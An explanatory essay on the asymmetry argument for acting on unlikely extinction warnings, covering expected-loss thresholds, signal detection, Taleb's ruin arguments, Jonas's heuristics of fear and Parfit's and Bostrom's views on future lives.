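# The asymmetry argument for existential risk: false alarms, irreversible loss and the record of doom predictions

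## What the argument claims

The asymmetry argument is that even a warning of human extinction that is unlikely to be true can deserve action, because ignoring a true warning would be so much worse than heeding a false one. The argument belongs to the study of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Critics most often answer with the track-record objection, which is that many past predictions of doom have failed and that this is evidence against the next one.

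On September 9, 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on making AI systems behave as intended, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Nine days later, the political scientist John Mueller responded to that figure in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026). He called such concerns "hardly new" and compared them with a century of alarms that came to nothing.

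The asymmetry argument itself has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Extinction is irreversible. Nobody remains afterwards to rebuild.
2. A false alarm is recoverable. People who guard against a danger that was never there lose money, time or a useful technology, but they can notice the mistake and change course.
3. For the danger in question, the probability of extinction is not negligible.
4. Some available precaution would lower that probability.
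5. So some precautions are worth taking, even if most warnings of extinction are false.

The conclusion is modest. Someone could accept every premise and support a monitoring programme but still oppose a ban. The argument also needs an assumption about cost, since a precaution that reduced the probability by one part in a trillion and cost a year of the world's income would satisfy premise 4 without being worth the money. The lowest probability at which a given precaution is worth its cost is its action threshold. Premises 3 and 4 also need a separate defence for each hazard, because good evidence about asteroids doesn't support a warning about bacteria.

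### From Cold War writing to existential risk studies

The idea of human extinction is fairly recent. Beard and Torres (2024) point out in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, that scientists mostly rejected the possibility of any species dying out until the zoologist Georges Cuvier showed that bones from Siberia and North America belonged to mammoths and mastodons. Novelists and poets were imagining the last human being by the early 19th century. But apart from the slow running-down of the universe, scientists did not agree on anything that might kill everyone until the second half of the 20th century.

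Even the atomic bomb did not immediately make most people fear human extinction. Between the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the philosopher Bertrand Russell began an article in which he wrote that mankind would have to find some common sense or perish. Yet according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, the worst case he went on to describe fell short of extinction, and most people at the time saw the bomb as a much more powerful weapon for states to use against each other. That changed with the hydrogen bomb. In 1955 Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a manifesto that a war with such weapons "might possibly put an end to the human race" by spreading radioactive particles, and they asked governments to act on that possibility.

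The journalist Jonathan Schell (1982) turned that into an explicit argument in *The Fate of the Earth*. He described the possible effects of a full-scale nuclear war, from a damaged ozone layer to failed harvests, but conceded that each step towards extinction was uncertain. The war might never come, the two sides might not fire everything, the global effects might be moderate, and the living world might withstand even severe effects. He granted that these were substantial reasons to think extinction unlikely even in a nuclear war. He still concluded that "we have no right to gamble", because nobody who loses this bet gets another chance. He drew an analogy with mathematics, treating the stake as infinite and arguing that "a fraction of infinity is still infinity".

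That analogy is stronger than the argument requires. If the stake is infinite, a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction carries the same expected loss as a one-in-two chance, and premise 3 becomes unnecessary. A very large finite loss supports the same kind of conclusion, but the probability of the loss still matters. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in roughly this way twenty years later, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought it misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, but added that even about 1% would merit very serious attention because so much was at stake.

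Beard and Torres date the field of existential risk studies from those years. They describe a first wave of researchers with transhumanist hopes of using technology to surpass present human limits, and a second that grew after 2009 out of effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good. Researchers in the second wave gave great moral weight to the far future. Those in a later strand, closer to disaster studies and environmental science, study how global systems break down and are less interested in ethics. Van Munster and Sylvest, who work on international relations, return to the argument's older roots in Schell to trace where present worries about extinction came from.

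### What the terms mean

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while death is personal and terminal. Countries and peoples face endurable risks such as recession and terminal ones such as genocide. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. He defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

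The second half of that definition is contentious. Bostrom's 2013 version, which ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) adopts in his review of the evidence, *Extinction of the human species*, refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, and people disagree about what is desirable. *Democratising Risk*, a critique from within the field, describes Bostrom's definition as techno-utopian. The critics have a point, because Bostrom counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster, and plenty of people would call a long, comfortable future without new technology a success. The asymmetry argument doesn't need this half of the definition, though, because extinction alone is enough for premise 1.

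Existential risks also differ from global catastrophes, a looser category. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that some writers set the threshold at 10 million deaths and others at a tenth of the world's population. The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of everyone alive, so it meets the first threshold but not the second. It was not an existential disaster on any definition, because humanity recovered.

A false alarm is a warning of a catastrophe that would not have happened even if nobody had acted, such as a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast. If a pan catches fire and somebody hears the alarm and smothers the flames, the kitchen may also look fine the next morning, but the alarm was not false. So an undamaged kitchen is not enough to show that the alarm was wrong. A miss is a fire that nobody heard about because the alarm's battery was flat, or one that everybody slept through while the alarm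 rang.

A danger can be both a real risk and a false alarm. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have. Bostrom still classed the test as the first human-made existential risk, because "risk" in his sense depends on what people have reason to believe when they decide. Someone who refuses to pull the trigger of a revolver that may be loaded has not made a mistake if it turns out to be empty.

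A base rate is how often something has happened among past cases of the same kind, and the reference class is the set of cases that someone chooses to count. If a commuter's bus came late on 30 of the last 150 mornings, the base rate of lateness is 20%. If it snowed overnight, she might count only snowy mornings and find that the bus was late on six out of ten. Both figures are correct, and she has to decide which class to use for today.

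The same choice of reference class arises with extinction. Critics quoted in *Red teaming existential risk from AI* have noted that the base rate for human extinction is zero, and the essay concludes that any estimate of the threat from technology should start there. That rate takes human history so far as the class. If the class is species, the base rate is close to 100%, since nearly every species that ever lived has died out. The track-record objection uses a third class, past warnings of doom. Arithmetic can't settle which of these a new technology belongs to, and much of the disagreement about extinction is about that choice.

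Expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. If a $600 bicycle has a 10% chance of being stolen within a year, the owner's expected loss is $60. A $20 lock that halves that chance cuts the expected loss by $30, so it is worth buying. The bicycle probably would not have been stolen even without the lock, and the owner will probably never know whether the lock helped. A precaution can still be right when the danger it guards against usually doesn't occur.

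### Three separate questions

Arguments about extinction often conflate the probability of the catastrophe, how bad it would be, and what people should do given both. Researchers who try to measure these risks separate the three. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) treat the risk from a threat as its probability multiplied by its expected severity, and examine only the probability. They distinguish probability as the frequency of an event in repeated cases from probability as a degree of belief, which a person should revise as evidence comes in and be ready to defend with reasons. Nobody can observe repeated human extinctions, so most estimates in this field are degrees of belief.

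The track-record objection is about probability. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay on why modern societies keep expecting technology to destroy them, concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning, which should be judged separately from the general pattern. From the other side, *Memetic Judo #1*, which defends AI-safety concerns, grants that pointing to the failures of past doomsday prophets is technically valid, because it extends a historical trend, but considers it a weak argument. So a sceptic and a defender can agree about what sort of evidence the track record is, but they differ over how much weight it deserves.

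The asymmetry argument is about how to act on a risk. Suppose a careful person gives a new technology a 5% chance of killing everyone, then lowers the estimate to 1% after reading the history of failed warnings. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss falls from 400 million lives to 80 million. That drop may well be enough to rule out a very expensive precaution, but a cheap one looks as sensible as before. Both sides are right in this case, because the record is good evidence and the asymmetry still holds.

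If the record of doom predictions, together with everything else known about a hazard, makes its probability negligible, the argument fails at premise 3 for that hazard. The size of a loss, however, is never a reason to think it more likely. Someone who says that the stakes are too high for doubt has confused how bad the loss would be with how likely it is. Schell avoided this confusion, writing that the possibility of extinction and the certainty of it are scientifically quite different but morally the same. His moral claim is hard to accept as it stands, because a government facing certain extinction would have reason to spend almost everything it had on prevention, and one facing a 1% chance would not.

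The astronomer Carl Sagan asked for "higher standards of evidence" from apocalyptic predictions than from claims about less weighty matters, in a line that Beard and colleagues place at the head of their study. His demand seems to conflict with the asymmetry argument. It is reasonable as advice about probability, since anyone who announces a chance of extinction owes the public a careful account of where the number came from. As a rule for action, it would mean that the worse a danger was, the surer people would have to be before acting. Engineers do not follow that rule with bridges. They want good measurements before they announce that a bridge will fall, but they may close it to traffic if they suspect a crack.

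The asymmetry also does not amount to a rule of always planning for the worst case. Bostrom rejected that rule, which decision theorists call maximin, because no policy removes every chance of extinction, so the worst case is the same whatever people do. A planner who looked only at worst cases would have to assume that extinction was coming anyway and, Bostrom joked, would have everyone partying as if there were no tomorrow. He suggested maximising the probability of avoiding existential disaster, but only as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims too.

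### Why trial and error cannot work

Societies learn to handle most dangers through trial and error. After an airliner crashes, investigators study the wreckage, the manufacturer changes a part, and later flights are safer. Bostrom's examples include Chernobyl, the chemical disaster at Bhopal, epidemics and the world wars. Humanity survived these and developed its habits and institutions for dealing with risk from the experience. Extinction would leave no survivors, so "there is no opportunity to learn from errors," he wrote. People therefore have to foresee such a danger and pay for precautions without the visible disaster that usually persuades voters and governments to spend the money.

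This is the best support for premise 1, though it is easy to overstate. The final event is the only one we cannot learn from. Researchers can study small asteroid impacts, germs escaping from laboratories and close calls involving nuclear-armed states. Beard and colleagues describe estimates that combine the probabilities of such events, for example the chance that a laboratory worker catches a modified influenza virus and the chance that biosecurity then fails. These estimates can be very unstable. Two analyses of the influenza risk used the same simple model and arrived at probabilities that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

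The lack of feedback is also a problem for the people who give the warnings. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right, and over the years she learns how far to trust her judgement. Predictions of apocalypse, in Sagan's words, "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Someone who forecasts extinction can never learn from being proved right, which is a fair reason to be wary of very confident estimates, whether high or low.

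Without trial and error, the argument also depends more on premise 2, the claim that false alarms are recoverable, because people must take precautions before they know whether the danger is real. Whether the premise holds depends on the precaution. Bostrom called for a willingness to bear moral as well as economic costs, and in an extreme case he would have allowed a pre-emptive attack on a country that insisted on developing self-replicating nanotechnology without safeguards. A government that has bought too many asteroid telescopes can buy fewer next year, but one that has gone to war over a danger that did not exist cannot bring back the people killed, even though humanity survives.

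## Why unequal errors justify acting on unlikely warnings

The reasoning behind the $20 bicycle lock applies to any precaution and can be made exact with four variables. Let p be the probability that a catastrophe happens if nobody takes the precaution, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of the precaution, and e the fraction of p that the precaution removes. A precaution with e = 1 gives complete protection, and one with e = 0.1 reduces the probability by a tenth.

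Someone who does nothing has an expected loss of pL. Someone who takes the precaution pays C for certain and still faces the remaining risk, (1 − e)pL. So the precaution is worth taking when

C + (1 − e)pL < pL

Subtracting (1 − e)pL from both sides leaves C < epL, and dividing by eL gives the action threshold:

p > C/(eL)

For the bicycle lock, the threshold is 20/(0.5 × 600), or about 6.7%. The owner's chance of theft is 10%, so the lock is worth buying. It would not be worth buying in a town where thieves take one bicycle in 50 each year, because the chance of theft would be only 2%.

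The threshold for acting on a warning depends on how unequal the losses from the two mistakes are. Heeding a false alarm wastes C, while ignoring a true warning forgoes protection worth eL but saves C, a net loss of eL − C. If the two losses are equal, the threshold is 50%, and people should act only on warnings that are more likely true than false. If the loss from ignoring a true warning is 99 times the loss from heeding a false one, the threshold is 1%.

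### The threshold for extinction

If eight billion people are alive and each life is worth $1 million, L is $8 quadrillion. If a precaution costs $100 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from some hazard, eL is $800 trillion and the threshold is 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125%.

At that probability the precaution lowers the chance of extinction by only 1 in 80,000. In a population of eight billion, that saves an expected 100,000 lives, which at $1 million each are worth exactly the $100 billion.

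If a government hears 8,000 such warnings, each about a different hazard and right at the threshold, and pays for the precaution every time, then on average one warning is true, 7,999 are false alarms, and the government breaks even. In general, it breaks even if one warning in eL/C is true. Showing that 99% of extinction warnings are false therefore does not show that heeding them is a mistake, at least when the precaution is this cheap compared with the loss.

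This way of counting also has strange results for the imaginary government. Its 8,000 precautions would cost $800 trillion, several years of the whole world's income. Each precaution removes only a tenth of the risk, so humanity would probably still die out when the true warning came. The calculation gives a one-in-ten chance of saving everyone the same value as certainly saving one person in ten.

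The figure of 1 in 8,000 rests on these assumptions:

- Each life is worth $1 million, and losing everyone is exactly eight billion times as bad as losing one person.
- Only people alive now count. Anyone who also counts future generations gets a larger L and a lower threshold.
- The precaution removes a tenth of the risk, however large or small the risk is.
- The $100 billion is the whole cost, including any benefits that people give up, and the precaution cannot cause a catastrophe of its own.
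- The hazard either kills everyone or does no harm. A precaution that also prevents smaller disasters is a better buy than the calculation suggests.
- A loss in 30 years is as bad as the same loss tomorrow.
- The only alternative is to do nothing. In practice there may be a cheaper precaution, a better use for the money, or a good case for waiting a year to learn more.
- Only the average outcome matters, so a small chance of a huge loss is no worse than a certain loss with the same expected size.

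The value of e is usually the hardest of these to know. Engineers can test a model of a sea wall in a wave tank, but there is no comparable test of how far a treaty or a research programme lowers the chance of extinction. If the $100 billion removed only a thousandth of the risk, the threshold would rise from 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 80, and a warning with a probability of 1 in 1,000 would no longer meet it. If the precaution removed less than one 80,000th of the risk, the threshold would pass 100%, so the money would be wasted even if extinction were certain.

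The cost and effectiveness of a precaution also change with time. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020), which the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb wrote with co-authors during the Covid-19 pandemic, attributes lockdowns to the neglect of cheaper measures, such as border monitoring and early quarantine for travellers. It ends with a saying among traders: "if you must panic, it pays to panic early." Against something that spreads, an early precaution has a lower C and a higher e, so its threshold is lower, but the evidence for the warning is also weakest at that stage.

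### Why good alarms misfire

Signal detection theory is the mathematics of deciding whether something is there when the evidence is noisy. Suppose a smoke alarm measures particles in the air. On evenings of ordinary cooking the highest reading averages 10, and on evenings with a fire it averages 12. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the readings overlap, and no setting can catch every fire without sometimes triggering the alarm during ordinary cooking.

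If the owner sets the alarm to sound at 11, it misses 16% of fires and goes off on 16% of evenings without one. If she lowers the setting to 10, it misses 2% of fires but goes off on half of the evenings without one. The best setting depends on how common fires are and how bad each kind of mistake is. The alarm should sound at the reading where the probability of a fire, given everything she knows, reaches the action threshold.

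A better sensor would reduce both kinds of mistake. If fires pushed the average reading up to 14, an alarm set at 12 would miss 2% of fires and go off on only 2% of the other evenings. Nesse (2018) argues in *The smoke detector principle* that, for alarms in general, more information lets people have fewer false alarms and be just as safe. For extinction warnings, the better sensor is research into the hazard. Even research that doesn't settle the question can be worth a lot of money, because it moves some warnings clearly above the threshold and others clearly below it.

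Even with the better sensor, most alarms would be false. If there is a fire on one evening in 1,000, the alarm will almost certainly detect it, but it will also go off on about 23 of the other 999. About 96% of its alarms are therefore false, although it is right on 98% of evenings. A good detector of rare dangers produces a long list of false alarms, but so does a broken one that goes off at random, so the length of the list can't show whether the detector works.

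Biologists use the same theory to study when animals should flee. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models prey that listen for other species' warnings and must either flee or stay put. Fleeing uses energy. An animal that stays can keep feeding if there is no predator nearby, but it may die if there is one.

Nesse, who works on evolution and medicine, gives the example of an animal that hears a noise that might be a lion. Running away burns 100 calories, and a lion attack does as much harm as losing 10,000, so the animal should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. This is the threshold formula with e = 1, because Nesse assumes that running gives complete protection. If running worked only half the time, the threshold would be 2%.

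His conclusion that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms is true only for noises right at the threshold. The animal also runs from noises that are much more likely to come from lions, so its overall share of false alarms will be lower.

Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle and uses it to explain why the body's defences so often seem excessive. Anxiety, pain, coughing, vomiting and inflammation are unpleasant but usually do little harm, and going without them in real danger can be fatal. The principle also explains why doctors can usually suppress a cough or a fever safely. Occasionally, though, doing so causes severe harm, as when a patient takes too much cough suppressant after surgery and develops pneumonia. A doctor who looked only at what usually happens would conclude that coughing was pointless. According to *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review of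 evolutionary explanations, natural selection reduces the net harm from mistakes, not the number of them.

False alarms in the body also do harm, though. The same review describes how an overactive alarm system wastes energy, interferes with an animal's other activities and can shorten its life. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* discusses immune responses that injure the patient, although it suggests that these may be rarer than people think. In such cases C is not small, and some precautions against extinction might likewise do catastrophic harm.

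Nesse's principle is also weaker when applied to humanity as a whole. The body's alarms became well adjusted because animals with badly adjusted ones died young or wasted energy, and so left fewer offspring. Humanity's fears of extinction have not been through this kind of selection, because there is only one humanity and it is still here. So although the principle explains why a well-adjusted alarm would often go off when there is no danger, it gives no reason to think that people's fears of extinction are well adjusted.

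### The rule that is nearly always right

Scott Alexander's *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022) illustrates this problem with a set of parables. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Rock is Strong* quotes it at length and responds to it. In one of Alexander's parables, a queen rules an island with a volcano that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of erupting in any year. She founds a society of experts to watch it. Some study the lava honestly and occasionally report that it looks odd. The others secretly consult a rock carved with the words "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING".

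Each time an honest expert raises the alarm and nothing happens, the queen punishes him and promotes those who were confident that all was well. After 500 years, only the rock's followers are left. When the lava changes, the sulphur smells different and the ground begins to shake, they keep checking the rock until the volcano kills everyone. With those odds, the chance of at least one eruption in 500 years is 39%.

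The rule on the rock is right in 999 years out of 1,000, but it is useless to the queen because its answer never depends on the volcano. An honest expert who gives 20 false alarms in 1,000 years and catches the one eruption has a worse record, since she is right in only 980 years. But the queen does better with the expert if evacuating the island protects everyone and each evacuation costs less than a 21st of what the eruption would destroy. Counting right and wrong answers misses this because it gives every mistake the same weight.

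Alexander thinks real experts may come to behave like the rock for the same reason. Over an ordinary career, people who never raise a false alarm look more accurate and get promoted. He also worries about false confidence. Someone who starts out 99.9% sure that a disaster won't happen may consult several experts, hear them all agree, and become 99.999% sure. If the experts were only repeating the rule, their agreement added no evidence, and the person should have stayed at 99.9%.

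Mowshowitz replied that a rule like this is sometimes the best choice. His main example is another of Alexander's characters, a weatherman in a port who never forecasts hurricanes. Other forecasters sometimes do, and then merchants cancel their voyages. With the first weatherman as its forecaster, the port prospers until a hurricane sinks the ships and kills many people. Mowshowitz supposes that the chance of a hurricane was only about 2% even after one of the others warned of it, and he sees no sign that they did better than guessing. He compares them to a shaman who forecasts storms by throwing bones. If the bones carry no information, a village that ignores them is no less safe and doesn't have to keep tying everything down.

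Whether he is right about the port depends on the threshold. If ships are completely safe in harbour, cancelling voyages at a 2% risk makes sense only if it costs less than 2% of what the hurricane would destroy. For a town that lives by trade, it might easily cost more. Mowshowitz accepts that if the chance of a hurricane had been 20%, the weatherman would have deserved to lose his job.

He makes a similar case for a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin. On his figures, she sees 160,000 patients in 40 years and misses three fatal cancers, one of which nobody could have treated. A more careful doctor would have had to examine 80,000 people for each life saved, and would have sent many for tests and treatments they didn't need. If a life is valued at $1 million, each examination would be worth it only if it cost less than $12.50, including the patient's time and worry.

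Mowshowitz blames the queen, who asked for warnings and then punished people for giving them, though he doesn't defend the volcano cult. He argues that she should have worked out how often alarms ought to go off and become suspicious when too many years passed without one. He suggests occasionally having someone dump strange-smelling stuff by the volcano to see whether the experts would report it. He accepts that the calculation changes completely if the hurricane stands for something that would kill everyone, such as an engineered plague or an unsafe AI.

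One of his readers, a former lifeguard, gave a real example. The lifeguard looked over the pool every 15 to 30 seconds, and on any one look the chance that somebody was drowning was about 1 in 100,000. A guard who always assumed that the swimmers were fine would have been right 99.999% of the time, and at least one child would have died. The lifeguards at those pools made a few rescues each summer and lost nobody. Looking up takes almost no effort, so a warning much too weak to justify cancelling a fleet's voyages can still justify looking up.

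Mowshowitz's reply does weaken a careless version of the asymmetry argument, in which any warning of a large enough disaster deserves action. Like the rock, an uninformative warning or an ineffective precaution gives no protection.

### Taleb and the mathematics of ruin

The threshold formula uses averages, which can mislead when one possible outcome is ruin, a loss that leaves no chance to recover or learn. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) explains this with a casino. If 100 people each gamble for a day and the 28th loses everything, the 29th can still play, and the group's average result is a good guide to the odds. But a person who gambles every day and loses everything on day 28 cannot keep playing.

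Someone who takes a 1% risk of ruin 100 times has about a 37% chance of surviving, because 0.99 to the power of 100 is about 0.37. A smaller risk has the same effect if it is taken more often, so a 1-in-10,000 risk taken 10,000 times also leaves about a 37% chance of survival.

Suppose a gambler who takes the 1% risk earns 2% on her money each time she survives. Her expected wealth rises by almost 1% a round. After 100 rounds, a large group of such gamblers would have on average 2.65 times their starting money, but 63% of them would have nothing. The average is high only because the other 37% would have more than seven times what they started with. Humanity is in the position of a single gambler, with no others whose gains could make up for its losses.

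Taleb writes that rare, extreme risks "are not a renewable resource" because they add up. People who ride a motorcycle, smoke and fly their own plane can't judge each habit as if it were the only one. The same is true of governments. If a government ignores a 1-in-10,000 risk of extinction from each of a thousand technologies, it accepts a total risk of nearly 10%.

The expected-loss calculation still works under repeated exposure, and avoids that mistake, as long as nobody rounds small risks down to zero. With L at $8 quadrillion, a 1-in-10,000 risk has an expected loss of $800 billion, so a technology would have to be worth more than that each time the risk is taken.

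In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues measure harm by how much a disaster destroys and for how long. Extinction lasts forever, so they count the harm as infinite, and no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of it. They conclude that nobody should take an action that might cause ruin on a global scale without near-certainty that it is safe, and that the burden of proof falls on those who want to go ahead.

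They apply this only to harm that can spread through a whole system. Crossing the road is dangerous, but one pedestrian's mistake doesn't kill everybody else. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is good enough for small-scale nuclear power, since an accident would be local. They consider genetically modified crops different, because the plants can breed with wild relatives and nobody could reverse the spread.

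Treating the loss as infinite causes the same problem here as it did for Schell. Almost any action could conceivably lead to extinction, so a rule against every non-zero risk would forbid almost everything. Taleb and colleagues answer that "some classes of risk can be deemed to be practically of probability zero", because the earth has survived trillions of natural variations. But if the loss is infinite, only a probability of exactly zero is low enough. Accepting any higher probability means setting a threshold again.

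Their claim that ruin is eventually certain also assumes that the risk doesn't shrink. If a society took a 1% risk of ruin and halved the risk each time after that, its chance of surviving forever would be about 98%. Their argument therefore depends heavily on whether a risky experiment is a one-off or the first of thousands. The threshold formula applies to a single decision without any such assumption.

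Taleb's view of ruin draws on work by the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, who compared how one person's wealth grows over time with the average across many people. Economists have criticized this approach, and *Exploring ergodicity in the context of longtermism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes one of their thought experiments. A person with $10,000 can choose a process that shrinks it to half a cent over three rounds, or a gamble with a 99.9% chance of $10 million and a 0.1% chance of nothing. The critics argue that someone who judges by average growth would have to take the half cent, which hardly anyone would choose, because any chance of ending with zero makes the average growth rate infinitely bad. A person might well refuse a 0.1% risk of human extinction, but that would be because extinction is so much worse than bankruptcy. Weighing each possible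 loss by its size and probability already accounts for that difference.

Taleb and colleagues also argue, without relying on infinities, that more uncertainty can be a reason for more caution where ruin is possible, although people often say that a model is too uncertain to justify precautions. Suppose a forecaster expects a safe outcome and ruin lies four standard deviations away. On a bell curve, the chance of ruin is about 3 in 100,000. If her errors are 50% larger than she thought, ruin is only 2.7 standard deviations away, and its chance is nearly 4 in 1,000, more than 100 times higher. Larger errors also make very good outcomes more likely, but this doesn't compensate for the added risk, since people have to survive to enjoy them.

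Taleb and colleagues use this argument against people who cite doubts about climate models as a reason to do less. But it doesn't apply to every kind of doubt. A physicist who finds an error in the argument that a particle collider will destroy the earth has good reason to lower her estimate of the danger.

Their principle also supports a narrower set of precautions than the asymmetry argument does. They favour removing the source of a danger and are wary of adding anything new, because interventions tend to have unforeseen side effects. This is a much better argument for refusing to release an organism than for spending $100 billion on a defence against one.

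### Jonas and the prophecy of doom

The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas arrived at a strict rule about catastrophe without using the mathematics of risk. His book *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, has a section on the "prevalence of the bad over the good prognosis". *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) quotes him as saying that people should "give the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Jonas reasoned that modern technology had raised the stakes enormously, and that people could not predict its effects well enough to trust the good forecasts. He based the rule on an absolute prohibition against gambling with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole.

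Jonas worried less about nuclear war than about slow disasters caused by growing production, consumption and population. He thought people naturally fear a sudden violent death, and that this fear could keep them away from nuclear war. But fear for people who will live long after us doesn't come naturally, so he thought we had a duty to cultivate it by imagining what might happen to them. He called this a "heuristics of fear". Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *The Heuristics of Fear*, explains that for Jonas such fear also teaches people what they value, because they often recognise it only when they see it under threat. The imagined disaster doesn't have to be likely to teach them this.

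He also defended people whose warnings fail to come true. They speak up to prevent the disaster, so "it would be the height of injustice later to deride the 'alarmists'", as quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* makes a similar point about the American health official Anthony Fauci, who warned in June 2020 that Covid-19 infections could reach 100,000 a day. Taleb and his co-authors read this as a statement of what could happen if people did nothing, and argue that nobody should judge it right or wrong as a forecast, though that defence is fair only when people act on the warning.

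Jonas's rule resembles the precautionary principle in environmental law, and Dinneen reports that scholars generally credit him with laying its foundation. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, thinks the two are far apart. The legal principle allows governments to act before the science is certain, then adjust their measures as they learn more, taking cost into account. Jonas believed that the uncertainty would never end. On Guillaume's reading, the mere possibility of the worst case is decisive for Jonas, whatever its probability.

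Someone can follow Jonas's rule without estimating p, which is attractive when every estimate is a guess. But the rule doesn't help when there is a prophecy of doom on both sides. A minister deciding whether to build nuclear power stations might hear that reactors will poison the earth, and also that without them climate change will ruin it. With no prophecy of bliss to set aside, the minister has to ask which disaster is more likely (p) and which precaution would work better (e). People can also imagine any number of disasters. Jonas wanted a new science of prediction to describe the ones worth fearing, but its practitioners could hardly choose among them without some idea of how likely each one was.

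Jonas doesn't need a price for a human life either. He held that humanity has a duty to exist, whether or not its past record deserves it, because without human beings there would be no responsibility in the world. Many people who find it absurd to value humanity at $8 quadrillion will prefer this argument, which also covers people not yet born, whom the $8 quadrillion leaves out. But anyone who adopts it has to accept the duty without proof. Dinneen points out that Jonas introduced his imperative as an axiom. He also cites a note in which Jonas admitted that a related axiom, that having purposes is better than having none, relied on people's spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible views.

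## How much is lost if humanity dies out

The $8 quadrillion in the earlier calculation counted only the eight billion people now alive. Many philosophers think this leaves out most of the loss. The best-known argument for their view comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit, at the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and one that kills everyone. He assumed that each is worse than the one before, and asked which of the two differences is greater.

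Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times the difference between the two wars. Parfit expected most people to think the first difference was greater, and he thought they were wrong. He argued that the earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and that civilization is only a few thousand years old. If that whole possible history took a day, the part so far would have lasted less than a second. Eighty million survivors, about the population of Germany, could have descendants for the rest of it.

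Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness, so they would count the loss as all the happiness that future people would have had. The second group cares little about that sum but values science, art and progress towards a just world, and believes that the highest achievements are still to come. Both groups have to assume that the survivors of the smaller war would recover. If the survivors died out within a few generations, the two wars would cause nearly the same loss.

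Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested Parfit's prediction in 2019 on 1,251 members of the British public. In the version described in The Psychologist, the smaller catastrophe kills 80% of people, so extinction kills 1.6 billion more. Even so, fewer than a quarter of participants thought the difference between 80% dying and extinction was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than today's (Shulman and Thornley, 2024, *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*). Many people apparently overlook Parfit's reason rather than reject it, though the 77% figure depends on the assumption of a good future.

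### Bostrom's estimates of future lives

Bostrom estimated the number of possible future lives in a 2013 paper. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for the next billion years, and each lives for about a century, 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) more people could live. If people also settle the part of the universe they can reach, his lower bound was 10³⁴ years of biological human life, or 10³² lives of a century each. If future minds run mainly on computers, his lower bound was 10⁵⁴ years of experience, or 10⁵² such lives. The last figure assumes that a mind running on a computer can have experiences like ours and that those experiences matter as much.

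The table applies these figures to the earlier $100 billion precaution, which removes a tenth of the risk from one hazard. It again uses a value of $1 million per life.

| Lives that count | Number | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 8 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| People on earth over a billion years | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Biological humans across the reachable universe | 10³² | 1 in 10²⁶ |
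| Minds running on computers | 10⁵² | 1 in 10⁴⁶ |

Almost any hazard anyone can describe would pass the last two thresholds, so premise 3, that the probability is not negligible, would rule out hardly anything. Many people take that as a sign that something has gone wrong. This dispute is part of the problem of fanaticism. Bostrom didn't need the larger figures, though. He calculated that even with 10¹⁶ lives at stake, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people.

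### Does anyone lose by not being born?

Parfit's utilitarians count a happy life that never begins as a loss. On person-affecting views it is not a loss, because an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. For example, a couple who decide not to have a child have not wronged the child. On these views extinction is terrible because it kills eight billion people, and the billion years without people afterwards do not make it worse.

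Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar conclusion through contractualism, a theory that judges conduct by whether anyone could reasonably object to the principles behind it. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of births, end rational life and civilization, bring pain or death to existing people, and traumatise them. She argues that a contractualist can accept only the last two. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that she assumes too quickly that people who might never exist can have no claims on us.

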